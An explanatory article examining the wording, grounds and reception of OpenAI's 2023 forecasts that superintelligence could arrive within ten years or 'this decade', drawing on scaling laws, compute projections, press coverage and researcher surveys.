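# OpenAI's 2023 forecast that superintelligence could arrive within a decade

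## What did OpenAI predict in 2023, and in what words?

In mid-2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published two short statements about how soon AI might overtake people. On 22 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. On 5 July Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive "this decade", and gave themselves four years to work out how to control it. Journalists and later commentators often merged the two statements into a single prediction of superintelligence within ten years. The statements themselves were more cautious and, in places, less clear.

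### The setting and the vocabulary

Altman and a small group of colleagues announced OpenAI in December 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (2025), Altman remembered the early days as fifteen people sitting around trying to work out how to make progress. The company was little known outside its field for most of its first seven years. At the end of November 2022, it released ChatGPT, which answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. In March 2023, it released GPT-4, a much stronger language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next). After GPT-4, Altman wrote, AGI was suddenly "no longer a crazy thing to consider".

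By then a public argument about the dangers of AI was under way. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in training stronger models, which OpenAI rejected. In mid-May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked for regulation. The May statement followed within a week. On the same day, Fortune (2023) reported, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI was too important not to regulate. So OpenAI's leaders were speaking to legislators and reporters who had known about ChatGPT for six months, many of whom had never come across the word superintelligence. OpenAI itself had hardly used it. *Superintelligence* (2023), an essay written that week for the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, found that the term had come up only twice on OpenAI's official blog since 2015, both times in 2023.

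AGI and superintelligence are easy to confuse, but OpenAI distinguished them in 2023 and described superintelligence as far more capable than AGI. The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, explained the difference in a newsletter that July. General intelligence means breadth, such as a person's ability to learn to drive a car, take a derivative and play the piano. A superintelligent system would have that breadth and also be much more intelligent than any human. The Center conservatively estimated that such a system might be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees.

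Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Leike explained that July to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, developers show a person several answers from the model, ask which one the person prefers, and train the model on those preferences. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike expected it to fail once AI systems did things people could no longer judge. OpenAI called the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence "superalignment".

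Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Leike told Wiblin that it had played a major part in all the headline results of the previous ten years. It was also expensive; Microsoft had reportedly supplied OpenAI with billions of dollars' worth of cloud computing since 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI ‘superintelligence’* (2023). OpenAI's promise in July to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence was therefore news.

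### The ten-year forecast

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the May statement, is a blog post of about 800 words, mostly about how governments and companies should oversee very powerful AI. In its opening sentence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, given "the picture as we see it now", it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. Ten years from publication is 22 May 2033. The quotation researcher O'Toole (2023), in *Quote*, sent the sentence to an American Dialect Society mailing list the morning after publication, remarking that only hindsight could show how much it mattered.

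The forecast comes true only if AI passes both thresholds, since the authors joined them with "and". The expert-skill threshold is a test of quality. "Most" presumably means more than half of all domains, but the authors didn't list the domains or say whether surgery or plumbing counts as one. They also compared AI with experts in general, so a system that beat the ordinary specialist but lost to the best person alive might well qualify.

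The corporation threshold concerns quantity, and it is even vaguer. "Productive activity" could mean revenue, value added, or the number of employees whose work the machines could do, and these measures would give quite different results for the same company. The post also refers to "AI systems" in the plural, without specifying whether they are to be counted together or individually. The bar is fairly low if all the AI in the world combined has to match one very large firm, but far higher if a single system has to do it.

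The sentence containing the ten-year forecast does not use the word "superintelligence". The post's subtitle defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", and a system could meet both of the forecast's thresholds without fitting that definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is similar to exceeding experts in most domains. Taken by itself, the forecast reads like a forecast of AGI, perhaps of a strong form of it. Readers understandably take it to be about superintelligence because it opens a post with superintelligence in the title, and the next paragraph begins with superintelligence's upsides and downsides.

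The Algorithmic Bridge spotted the gap at once. Its essay thought AGI by 2033 was a reasonable reading of the sentence, but superintelligence by 2033 would be too soon even by optimists' standards. It called the ambiguity intentional, a way to make a distant problem feel urgent, and admitted using the same trick in its own headline, which announced that OpenAI says we have ten years to prepare. Intent is hard to prove from an 800-word post, but the complaint about definitions is stronger, because the post explained superintelligence only by comparison with AGI, which it did not explain. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* also noted the missing specification.

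The merged reading still has some support. Writers who thought superintelligence was many decades away would be unlikely to introduce it with a ten-year date, and six weeks later one of the three, Sutskever, put his name to a text that gave a date for superintelligence itself.

### "This decade"

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team under Sutskever and Leike. Its forecast is one sentence: "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade."

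People who quote this sentence tend to leave out the first half, where Leike and Sutskever conceded that superintelligence "seems far off now." The words "we believe" are also easy to misread. They said they believed superintelligence *could* arrive even though it seemed far off, which is a belief about what is possible and gives little indication of what is likely.

In a rarely quoted footnote (A) to the word "superintelligence" in that sentence, Leike and Sutskever explained that they had chosen the term over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". They wrote that they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so they had chosen the harder problem of aligning a much more capable system. The July threshold is therefore well above the one in May. Later that month, in an interview with Filan (2023) published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike*,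 Leike described superintelligence as a system vastly smarter than humans that might think much faster than they do and could work alongside many copies of itself.

The date is less clear than the threshold. "This decade" could mean the 2020s, which end at about the start of 2030, or the ten years from when OpenAI was writing, which end in July 2033. Reporters read it both ways. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* said superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, and SiliconANGLE likewise wrote "by the end of the decade". Voicebot's *OpenAI Creates ‘Superalignment’ Team to Safeguard Against a Generative AI Skynet* said it could arrive within the next ten years.

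In ordinary English, "this decade", said in 2023, usually means by 2030. Sutskever had also just signed a post containing the phrase "within the next ten years", so that wording was available. But OpenAI's later statements suggest that it meant within ten years. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which introduced the new team's first paper, said that superintelligence, now defined as "AI vastly smarter than humans", could be developed within the next ten years. OpenAI used nearly the same words in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the notice of a $10 million research fund launched alongside the paper. McKay, a journalist who covered the fund in *OpenAI Believes Superhuman AI Could Emerge Within the Decade*, wrote "within the next 10 years" in the article's first sentence, apparently seeing no difference between that phrase and the one in the headline.

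The team may have meant ten years all along, or it may have relaxed the date between July and December. The December wording is consistent with both, because anything that could happen by 2030 could also happen by 2033. A fair test of the July claim therefore has to use both dates, though the calendar reading, 2030, is somewhat more natural.

### The four-year goal

The most prominent number in the July announcement is four years, the time Leike and Sutskever allowed for solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Leike told Filan the deadline was mid-2027.

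OpenAI's goal of solving alignment by 2027 was a target rather than a forecast, so the company could miss it without having been mistaken about the world. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and wrote that they were "not guaranteed to succeed". The deadline doesn't imply that OpenAI expected superintelligence in about 2027, though one of Wiblin's listeners made that connection and asked whether four years was roughly when Leike expected AGI.

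Leike answered that nobody really knows. Many people at OpenAI thought that AI systems might become much more capable over the next few years, and the team wanted to solve the problem before anyone needed the solution. Leike called four years "kind of a middle ground" between not knowing how much time there was and wanting an ambitious deadline that kept the work urgent but that the team could realistically meet. Leike also told Filan what would happen if AI progressed at a different pace. If progress slowed, the models would be too weak to help with the research and the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less pressing. If progress sped up so much that superintelligence came before the four years were over, the plan would have to change. Leike thus left open whether superintelligence would come before or after mid-2027.

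The goal rested on a different kind of prediction, about the research. Leike told Wiblin that the team's approach was "pretty likely going to work", which is firmer than the wording in either OpenAI text about the arrival of superintelligence.

| Claim | Hedge | Threshold | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year forecast, 22 May 2023, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (OpenAI) | "conceivable", on "the picture as we see it now" | AI exceeds expert skill in most domains and matches the output of one of the largest corporations | 22 May 2033 |
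| Arrival of superintelligence, 5 July 2023, by Leike and Sutskever (OpenAI) | "seems far off now", "could", and the uncertainty in footnote A | Superintelligence, far above AGI | About 2030 on the calendar reading, July 2033 on the ten-year reading |
| Restatement, 14 December 2023, by members of the Superalignment team (OpenAI) | "could" | AI vastly smarter than humans | December 2033 |
| Four-year goal, 5 July 2023, by Leike and Sutskever (OpenAI) | None needed: a target, with success "not guaranteed" | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 |

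### How much "conceivable" and "could" commit their authors to

None of the forecasts comes with a probability. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock warned that a forecaster who says something could or might happen may be saying "almost anything".

People interpret even more definite-sounding phrases very differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise in which participants put a number on a "fair chance" of success, a phrase an adviser used before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%. "Conceivable" is looser than "fair chance", and someone could sincerely call the ten-year forecast conceivable whether they gave it a probability of 5% or 50%.

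Suppose AI has not passed the two thresholds by 22 May 2033. Someone who meant 5% had given that outcome a probability of 0.95, and someone who meant 50% had given it 0.50, so neither would have been proved wrong. The outcome would favour the 5% forecaster by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1, which is very weak evidence against the 50% forecaster. An observer who started with even odds on which of the two was better calibrated would move only to about 66 to 34. Had OpenAI's leaders said 95% instead, they would have given failure a probability of just 0.05, and the same comparison with the 5% forecaster would go against them by 19 to 1, which would be a serious embarrassment.

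If AI does pass both thresholds in time, that would count for more than a failure would, because it would favour a 50% forecast over a 5% one by 10 to 1. OpenAI's leaders never gave a number, so they could then take credit for having meant the higher figure, and they had very little to lose if they were wrong.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of psychological studies, describes work by Teigen and Filkuková on how people use words like "will" and "can". Participants learned that a batch of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They said that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and *can* last 3.5, the top of the range, while "likely" went to the middle. If people use "could" about dates in the same way, then "could arrive this decade" marks the early edge of what Leike and Sutskever thought possible, and their central expectation would be somewhat later. This reading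 extrapolates from batteries, but it fits with "seems far off now".

It is harder to know what people inside the company privately expected. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki, then OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a night in mid-2023 after a project on reasoning models produced its first strong results. In his account, two researchers stayed at the office because of the thought that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves "in our lifetime". A lifetime is much longer than a decade, but Pachocki wrote the phrase three years after the event, so its exact wording is not strong evidence of what they expected at the time.

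OpenAI could have used more precise language for its 2023 forecasts. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of presenting the guidelines for American intelligence analysts, which assign a probability range to each approved expression. "Very unlikely", for example, means 5 to 20%. "Conceivable" and "could" are not approved expressions. In his December 2025 anniversary essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years. "Almost certain" is an approved expression, meaning 95 to 99%. That forecast will have failed if December 2035 passes without superintelligence, whereas the two from 2023 can hardly be proved wrong.

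Still, by calling superintelligence conceivable within ten years, OpenAI rejected the view, held by many people in 2023, that it was out of the question. The claim was also strong enough to support OpenAI's argument for preparing early, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify preparation.

### What the press made of it

Headlines usually kept the hedge "could" but overstated what could happen. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* stayed close to the forecast, though the article called what OpenAI had described as conceivable "Altman's prediction". Business Insider's *ChatGPT's makers say AI could surpass humanity within the next 10 years* changed surpassing experts in most domains to surpassing humanity. Fox News reported Altman's warning that AI could replace professional experts, which is a claim about jobs, while OpenAI had written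 only about skill and output. A machine may be better than a doctor at diagnosis for years before any hospital lets the doctor go.

Other outlets applied the forecast to superintelligence by treating it and AGI as the same thing. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) told readers that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever considered superintelligence achievable in the next ten years, though they had written no sentence saying so. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* also equated the two terms. Its headline dropped a hedge as well, saying "impossible" where the three had called superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop".

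The July announcement was reported less accurately, perhaps because "could" is easy to drop. CoinGeek wrote that OpenAI predicts AI systems "will achieve superintelligence before the end of the decade", which turns a possibility into a certainty and assumes that "decade" meant the calendar decade. Hypebeast's *OpenAI Is Assembling a Team To Control ‘Superintelligent’ AI* reported that the company believed superintelligence *will* become a threat over the next decade. Leike and Sutskever had also written that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems, which The Washington Times (2023) changed to "will help". The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI says it is doubling down on preventing AI from 'going rogue'* kept "could arrive this decade" but said the authors had "predicted" it.

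As people repeated the two statements, they conflated them. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, offers an audio version of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's *Governance of Superintelligence*. Its summary says the three discuss "the AI systems arriving this decade", but that phrase comes from the July announcement. In May they had written about what was conceivable within ten years.

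## What did the dates rest on?

Neither statement included a model, data or a probability. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appealed to "the picture as we see it now" but didn't describe it. In July, Leike and Sutskever gave no support for "this decade", and the December restatement included none either. A few days before the restatement appeared, Collin Burns, a member of the team, told an audience that OpenAI had formed it because the company thought smarter-than-human systems were possible in the relatively near future. This explains why the team existed but doesn't support the date.

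Readers have to piece together the grounds for the dates from what Altman, Sutskever and Leike said elsewhere in 2023, in interviews, talks and an essay. None of those remarks concludes with a specific year, so connecting them to 2030 or 2033 is an inference.

### What the authors said about timing

Three months before the ten-year forecast, Altman set out OpenAI's general outlook in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought progress would likely continue after the first AGI, possibly at the pace of the past decade for a long time, but allowed that it "could hit a wall". He also noted that most expert predictions in AI had been wrong so far, as in any new field. He was even less definite about timelines, writing that AGI could come "soon or far in the future".

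Sutskever was just as reluctant to give a date. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in March 2023 how long AGI would take, he would not give a number, partly because optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He compared the situation to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as if it can do everything but is still far from reliable. Patel also asked what share of the economy AI would make up by 2030, and Sutskever said he could imagine either a huge percentage or a disappointingly small one.

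A month later, in a talk that Stanford eCorner published as *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the host asked Sutskever when machines would learn and adapt faster than people. Sutskever was confident enough that it would happen that he wouldn't bet against it, but he said it might take "some number of years" or a disappointingly long time. The talk is dated 26 April, less than four weeks before he signed the ten-year forecast.

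These positions are compatible. Someone that uncertain can hardly rule out ten years, and "conceivable" claims little more than that. But the same uncertainty also makes five or twenty-five years conceivable, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI picked ten. When Patel asked how OpenAI had arrived at its forecast of a billion dollars in revenue for 2024, Sutskever said the company had watched the use of its earlier products grow and could extrapolate. Without such data, he said, the estimate might be off a hundredfold in either direction. OpenAI had no comparable data from which to extrapolate the arrival of superintelligence.

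Altman's later dates also look like round numbers. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 almost fourteen, which gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2038. Altman's anniversary forecast of December 2025, which The Decoder also covered, again allowed ten years, which moved the end of the window from 2033 to 2035. An end date calculated from a model would not move unless someone changed the inputs. The shift is only weak evidence that the dates were round numbers, because Altman was also far more confident by then.

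### How prediction error falls as compute grows

The most obvious sign of progress in May 2023 was the difference between GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model just before it, had scored in about the bottom tenth. Leike explained such gains to Wiblin by saying that many simple ideas work really well if developers scale them up and use a lot of compute. This experience probably shaped both forecasts, though neither text mentions it.

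Researchers had a more exact version of the recipe, known as a scaling law. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and its prediction error, or loss, depends on the probability it gave to the word that really did. If that probability was 1/8, the error is 3 bits, which is the uncertainty of someone choosing among eight equally likely words. If it was 1/2, the error is 1 bit. Training adjusts the model to bring the average error down. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, found that the error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, as long as developers choose a suitable model size for each budget. In symbols, with L for error and C for compute:

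L₂ / L₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^−0.05

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Another 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to grow exponentially, so any forecast of this kind depends heavily on the growth rate. The formula must also fail eventually, because real text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the error to zero.

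There is some evidence that Altman was relying on scaling laws at the time. In late May 2023, around the date of the ten-year forecast, he met about twenty developers in London. One of them, the start-up founder Raza Habib, published notes. According to Habib (2023), in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, OpenAI's internal data suggested that the scaling laws still held and that larger models would keep performing better. Habib adds that this is "strongly suggestive of shorter timelines" for AGI, which would connect scaling to a date. But that passage reads like his own commentary, and he doesn't attribute the inference to Altman. The notes are also second-hand. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported that Habib's post was taken down at OpenAI's request and that the company did not immediately respond to questions about it.

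Altman expected scaling to slow. Meyer (2023) reported that Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. In London, by Habib's account, Altman called this a misunderstanding. He said OpenAI had made its models millions of times bigger within a few years and could not keep that up, but they would probably still double or triple in size each year. (The claim of millions fits compute much better than the number of adjustable values in a model, the usual measure of size. GPT-1 had 117 million of these values, so a model a million times larger would have an implausible 117 trillion.) In Kahn's article, future models would be only two or three times bigger than GPT-4, whereas yearly doubling alone would make them about 1,000 times bigger after ten years. Habib's version is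 the better reading because Kahn was working from Habib's post, which says "each year".

Sutskever had explained at Stanford why advances had slowed. Progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was fast because companies already owned data centres and only had to decide to reassign them to a single training run. By 2023 the largest runs had used up that capacity, and new data centres take time to build. He still expected improvements at many other levels of the technology, and thought systems five to ten years on would be "much, much better", though he found it hard to say what they would look like.

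### A million-fold in ten years?

Training compute grew by an estimated 68-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It has never published a figure for GPT-4, and the usual estimate, about 2.1 × 10²⁵, comes from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 2.8 years apart, so compute grew about 4.5-fold a year (68^(1/2.8)). If it kept growing even 4-fold a year, it would increase by a factor of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, in ten years.

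The weakest input is the estimate for GPT-4. Halving it would lower the projected ten-year growth to about 300,000-fold, and doubling it would raise the projection to about 40 million-fold. The calculation also uses release dates, which only roughly match training dates.

The same calculation applies to Altman's "double or triple". Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so the result depends on whether the text grows along with the model. The last column below uses the 2020 formula far beyond the range in which anyone had tested it.

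| Assumption | Yearly growth in compute | Growth over ten years | Prediction error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size doubles each year, same amount of text | 2-fold | about 1,000-fold | 71% |
| Size triples each year, same amount of text | 3-fold | about 59,000-fold | 58% |
| Size and text both double each year | 4-fold | about 1 million-fold | 50% |
| Pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 continues | 4.5-fold | about 3.4 million-fold | 47% |
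| Size and text both triple each year | 9-fold | about 3.5 billion-fold | 33% |

So the million-fold figure is roughly what Altman's lower rate implies if the supply of text grows fast enough, which was uncertain. Sutskever told Patel that the supply of data was still quite good but would run out at some point, after which developers would need other ways to improve their models.

Money is a tighter limit. Altman said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A run with a million times the compute would cost at least $100 trillion at the same prices, close to the world's yearly output. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall 16-fold in a decade, and the run would still cost about $6 trillion. Chips were also scarce, and according to Habib, Altman said in London that the shortage was already delaying OpenAI's plans. It was therefore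 unrealistic to expect a million-fold increase in raw compute for a single model by 2033. A forecaster could still hope for an equivalent gain if better methods got more out of each operation, but then the forecast depends on future research as well as on a trend.

### From prediction error to expert skill

Even if the million-fold increase did happen, the formula predicts that it would halve the prediction error. An error of 3 bits would fall to 1.5, leaving the model as unsure as someone choosing among about three words instead of eight. The formula does not predict whether such a model could diagnose a rare disease or run a factory.

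No rule converts compute into "expert skill level in most domains". Patel asked Sutskever whether scaling laws showed how much more compute reasoning would need. Sutskever answered that the laws describe the accuracy of next-word prediction, and that linking this to reasoning is "a whole separate challenge". He believed there was a link but called it complicated, and he thought some predictions about specific capabilities were possible, though not simple or fine-grained ones.

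The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows why it is hard to predict a model's usefulness from its error. By the 2020 formula, 68 times the compute should lower the error by about 19%. Few people would have guessed from that number that a model could go from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably. It seems a small drop in error can bring a large gain in usefulness, which supports short timelines, but it also means that nobody could tell in advance how much a given drop would help. The corporation threshold is even harder to predict from error, because productive work also depends on reliability and on whether people let the machines do it. Patel asked Sutskever to suppose that language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the best explanation would be poor reliability, with users still having to check every answer.

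Two of the forecast's three authors also differed on a more basic question, whether a system that learns to imitate human writing can become better than the people it imitates. Sutskever told Patel that it could. He argued that to predict text very well, a model has to work out the thoughts and circumstances that produced it. A developer could then ask the model what a person with far greater insight would do, and it might extrapolate to that person even though no such person exists. Altman was more doubtful. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reports a talk at Cambridge later in 2023 in which he said "I think we need another breakthrough". Altman thought a superintelligence should be able to discover new physics, and that training a model to copy human text would not achieve that.

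The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Sutskever claimed only that extrapolation would work "to a pretty decent degree", but it matters for the two dates. Exceeding the ordinary expert in most domains might require little that human writing doesn't already contain, whereas a system vastly smarter than people would have to go well beyond it. So scaling, as the forecasters understood it, supports the ten-year forecast better than it supports superintelligence "this decade". Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, later moved closer to Altman's position. In a second interview with Patel, he described roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

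### Falling costs, competitors and AI that does research

In the May statement, OpenAI's leaders mentioned two trends that would bring superintelligence closer. The cost of building it was falling each year, they wrote, and the number of developers working on it was growing rapidly. They cited both trends at the end of the post, well away from the forecast, to argue that superintelligence would be difficult to stop. It is reasonable to read the trends as grounds for the date, but OpenAI's leaders did not present them that way.

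Nobody has built superintelligence, so "the cost to build it" presumably means the cost of reaching any given level of ability. A fall in that cost is consistent with Sutskever's remark at Stanford that larger models would take a lot of effort and cost. Having more developers makes the forecast more likely to come true, because it concerned AI systems in general and any company could fulfil it. Sutskever went further with Patel, guessing that if the pioneers of modern AI had never been born, the field would have arrived perhaps a year later. Chips would have kept improving, and someone else would have noticed what they could do.

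The expectation that AI would speed up AI research could best explain how the forecast got from expert-level AI to superintelligence. Altman wrote in his February essay that AGI might accelerate its own progress and cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, was "reasonably likely". He compared this to the systems that learned to play Go, Dota and StarCraft, some of which improved a lot from one week to the next.

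If AI does a share p of research work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that still need a person, and a forecaster watching the early stages would see little of it.

Leike named several reasons for caution. Large training runs take months, so a better idea takes time to produce a better model, and nobody knew how many easy gains in efficiency remained. Games have clear scores and fast simulations, which most research lacks. The process had not started either. Leike's colleagues had tried repeatedly to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful". In 2023 this basis for the dates was almost entirely a prediction. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI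 details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026 OpenAI was describing how AI sped up its own research.

### Why four years?

Leike, by contrast, did give a reason for the four-year goal. He told Filan in July 2023 that it had to be ambitious, achievable, and able to yield results that would still be useful "even if AI progress actually happens really fast". The last condition ties the goal to the forecast, since a ten-year research programme would have been more comfortable but would have finished too late to help if superintelligence came in six years.

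The July 2027 deadline was a planning choice under uncertainty. It fell two and a half years before 2030 and six years before July 2033, but Leike never presented it as either date minus a safety margin.

In its July announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons to think four years was achievable: promising ideas from preliminary experiments, better ways of measuring progress, and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models. Leike told Filan that the problem seemed very tractable and that two years of work had made this optimism much stronger. These are reasons to expect progress, but they would have supported a goal of three or seven years equally well.

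### The fullest written argument

The longest defence of such dates by someone from the team is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company had credited him as a contributor to the July 2023 announcement. The essay gives only Aschenbrenner's views and cannot show what Leike and Sutskever had in mind eleven months earlier, but it attempts the steps in the argument that they left out.

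Aschenbrenner started with "effective compute", which combines raw compute with improvements in method. If a new technique gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, effective compute has grown tenfold. Aschenbrenner estimated that each component grew about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold together, and projected a further increase of between a thousandfold and a million-fold in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 100,000-fold. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives the underlying claim that increases in effective compute had led to consistent increases in performance over several years. Aschenbrenner added gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer and work on long tasks, and concluded that AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. Large numbers of such systems would then compress ten years of progress in methods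 into a year or less, and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade.

The first step is the strongest. It extends measured trends over four years instead of ten, and by counting better methods it avoids much of the problem with the $100 trillion training run. Aschenbrenner also saw that budgets could not keep multiplying for long. He argued that because the largest increases had to come in the 2020s, AGI would probably arrive around then or else take much longer. This is a reason for singling out "this decade", which neither OpenAI text gave. But it only supports a claim about when AGI should be most likely to arrive, and doesn't establish how likely that is.

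The second step, from effective compute to the abilities of a researcher, is the weakest part of the argument. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and then extrapolated. Three points are few to extrapolate from, and the scale itself is doubtful. At Stanford, Sutskever had refused to express ChatGPT's learning ability as a fraction of a person's because he thought any such figure would mislead. The models knew far more than any human, but people could understand a subject deeply after reading very little about it. A high-school student grows up to be capable of research, but a system with a different mixture of strengths might learn a great deal more and still lack what research needs, or it might do excellent research while failing at things that children find easy.

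The final step, ten years of progress in one year, requires working ten times as fast. By the formula above, the part AI cannot speed up must then be at most a tenth of the original work. Experiments are the obvious obstacle, because they need compute, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Aschenbrenner replied that the automated researchers would use the chips better by running smaller tests, making fewer mistakes and thinking longer before each experiment. He may well be right, but in 2024 the size of that gain was a guess, and the date for superintelligence depends heavily on it.

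## How did the forecast compare with others in 2023, and why did critics doubt it?

OpenAI published no model behind its dates, so the best check is to compare them with the answers that academics, forecasting websites and a rival company gave to similar questions in 2022 and 2023. The ten-year forecast looks early but not extreme. The suggestion that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" was much further from what most AI researchers thought likely.

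### What AI researchers expected

The largest survey took place in October 2023, five months after the ten-year forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

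A straight line between those two points passes through 22% in 2033, the end of OpenAI's forecast period. The average researcher therefore gave about a one-in-five chance that machines would beat people at every task by then. OpenAI had forecast only that they could beat experts in most domains, so anyone who held the average researcher's view would have had to agree that its forecast was conceivable.

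The survey supports the July statement much less. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching the every-task milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Combining those answers with the dates above, again interpolating linearly, gives about a 3% chance of superintelligence by July 2033. No respondent gave that number, and it mixes averages with medians, but it is low enough to conclude that Leike and Sutskever took seriously a possibility the typical researcher thought very unlikely.

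These figures, however, depend heavily on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, and they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so this should happen at about the same time as machines mastering every task, yet the median date is 69 years later. The team could not explain the gap. For every task, respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% mark 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for a probability by a given year implied 34 years. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, though the team checked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect.

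### Estimates based on compute

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to calculate a date. Her 2020 model estimated when "transformative AI", meaning AI that profoundly changes the world economy, would arrive. She used the human brain as a guide to how large an AI model would have to be, applied scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need, and then estimated when someone could afford that much compute. In 2022 she updated her personal forecast to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by about 2040. Her previous date for 50% was ten years later. Interpolating gives about 25% for 2033, close to the figure from the survey.

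Other models produced very different dates. An approach from Epoch AI resembled Cotra's but relied on scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain, and its default settings produced a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those settings extrapolated past trends and did not represent the considered view of Epoch's staff. The models that Grace and colleagues list have median dates ranging from 2052 to after the year 3000. Publishing a model would therefore have made OpenAI's reasoning easier to criticise, but would not have settled the date.

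Some of this spread comes from different definitions, but a good deal of it doesn't. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, records a 2023 written discussion among three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question. All three estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40.

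Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much compute transformative AI would take. Developers could keep increasing compute quickly for a few years by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would more likely come after. Erdil doubted the whole approach of forecasting from compute, giving a 50% chance that such a model would prove to capture most of what mattered. If it did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales.

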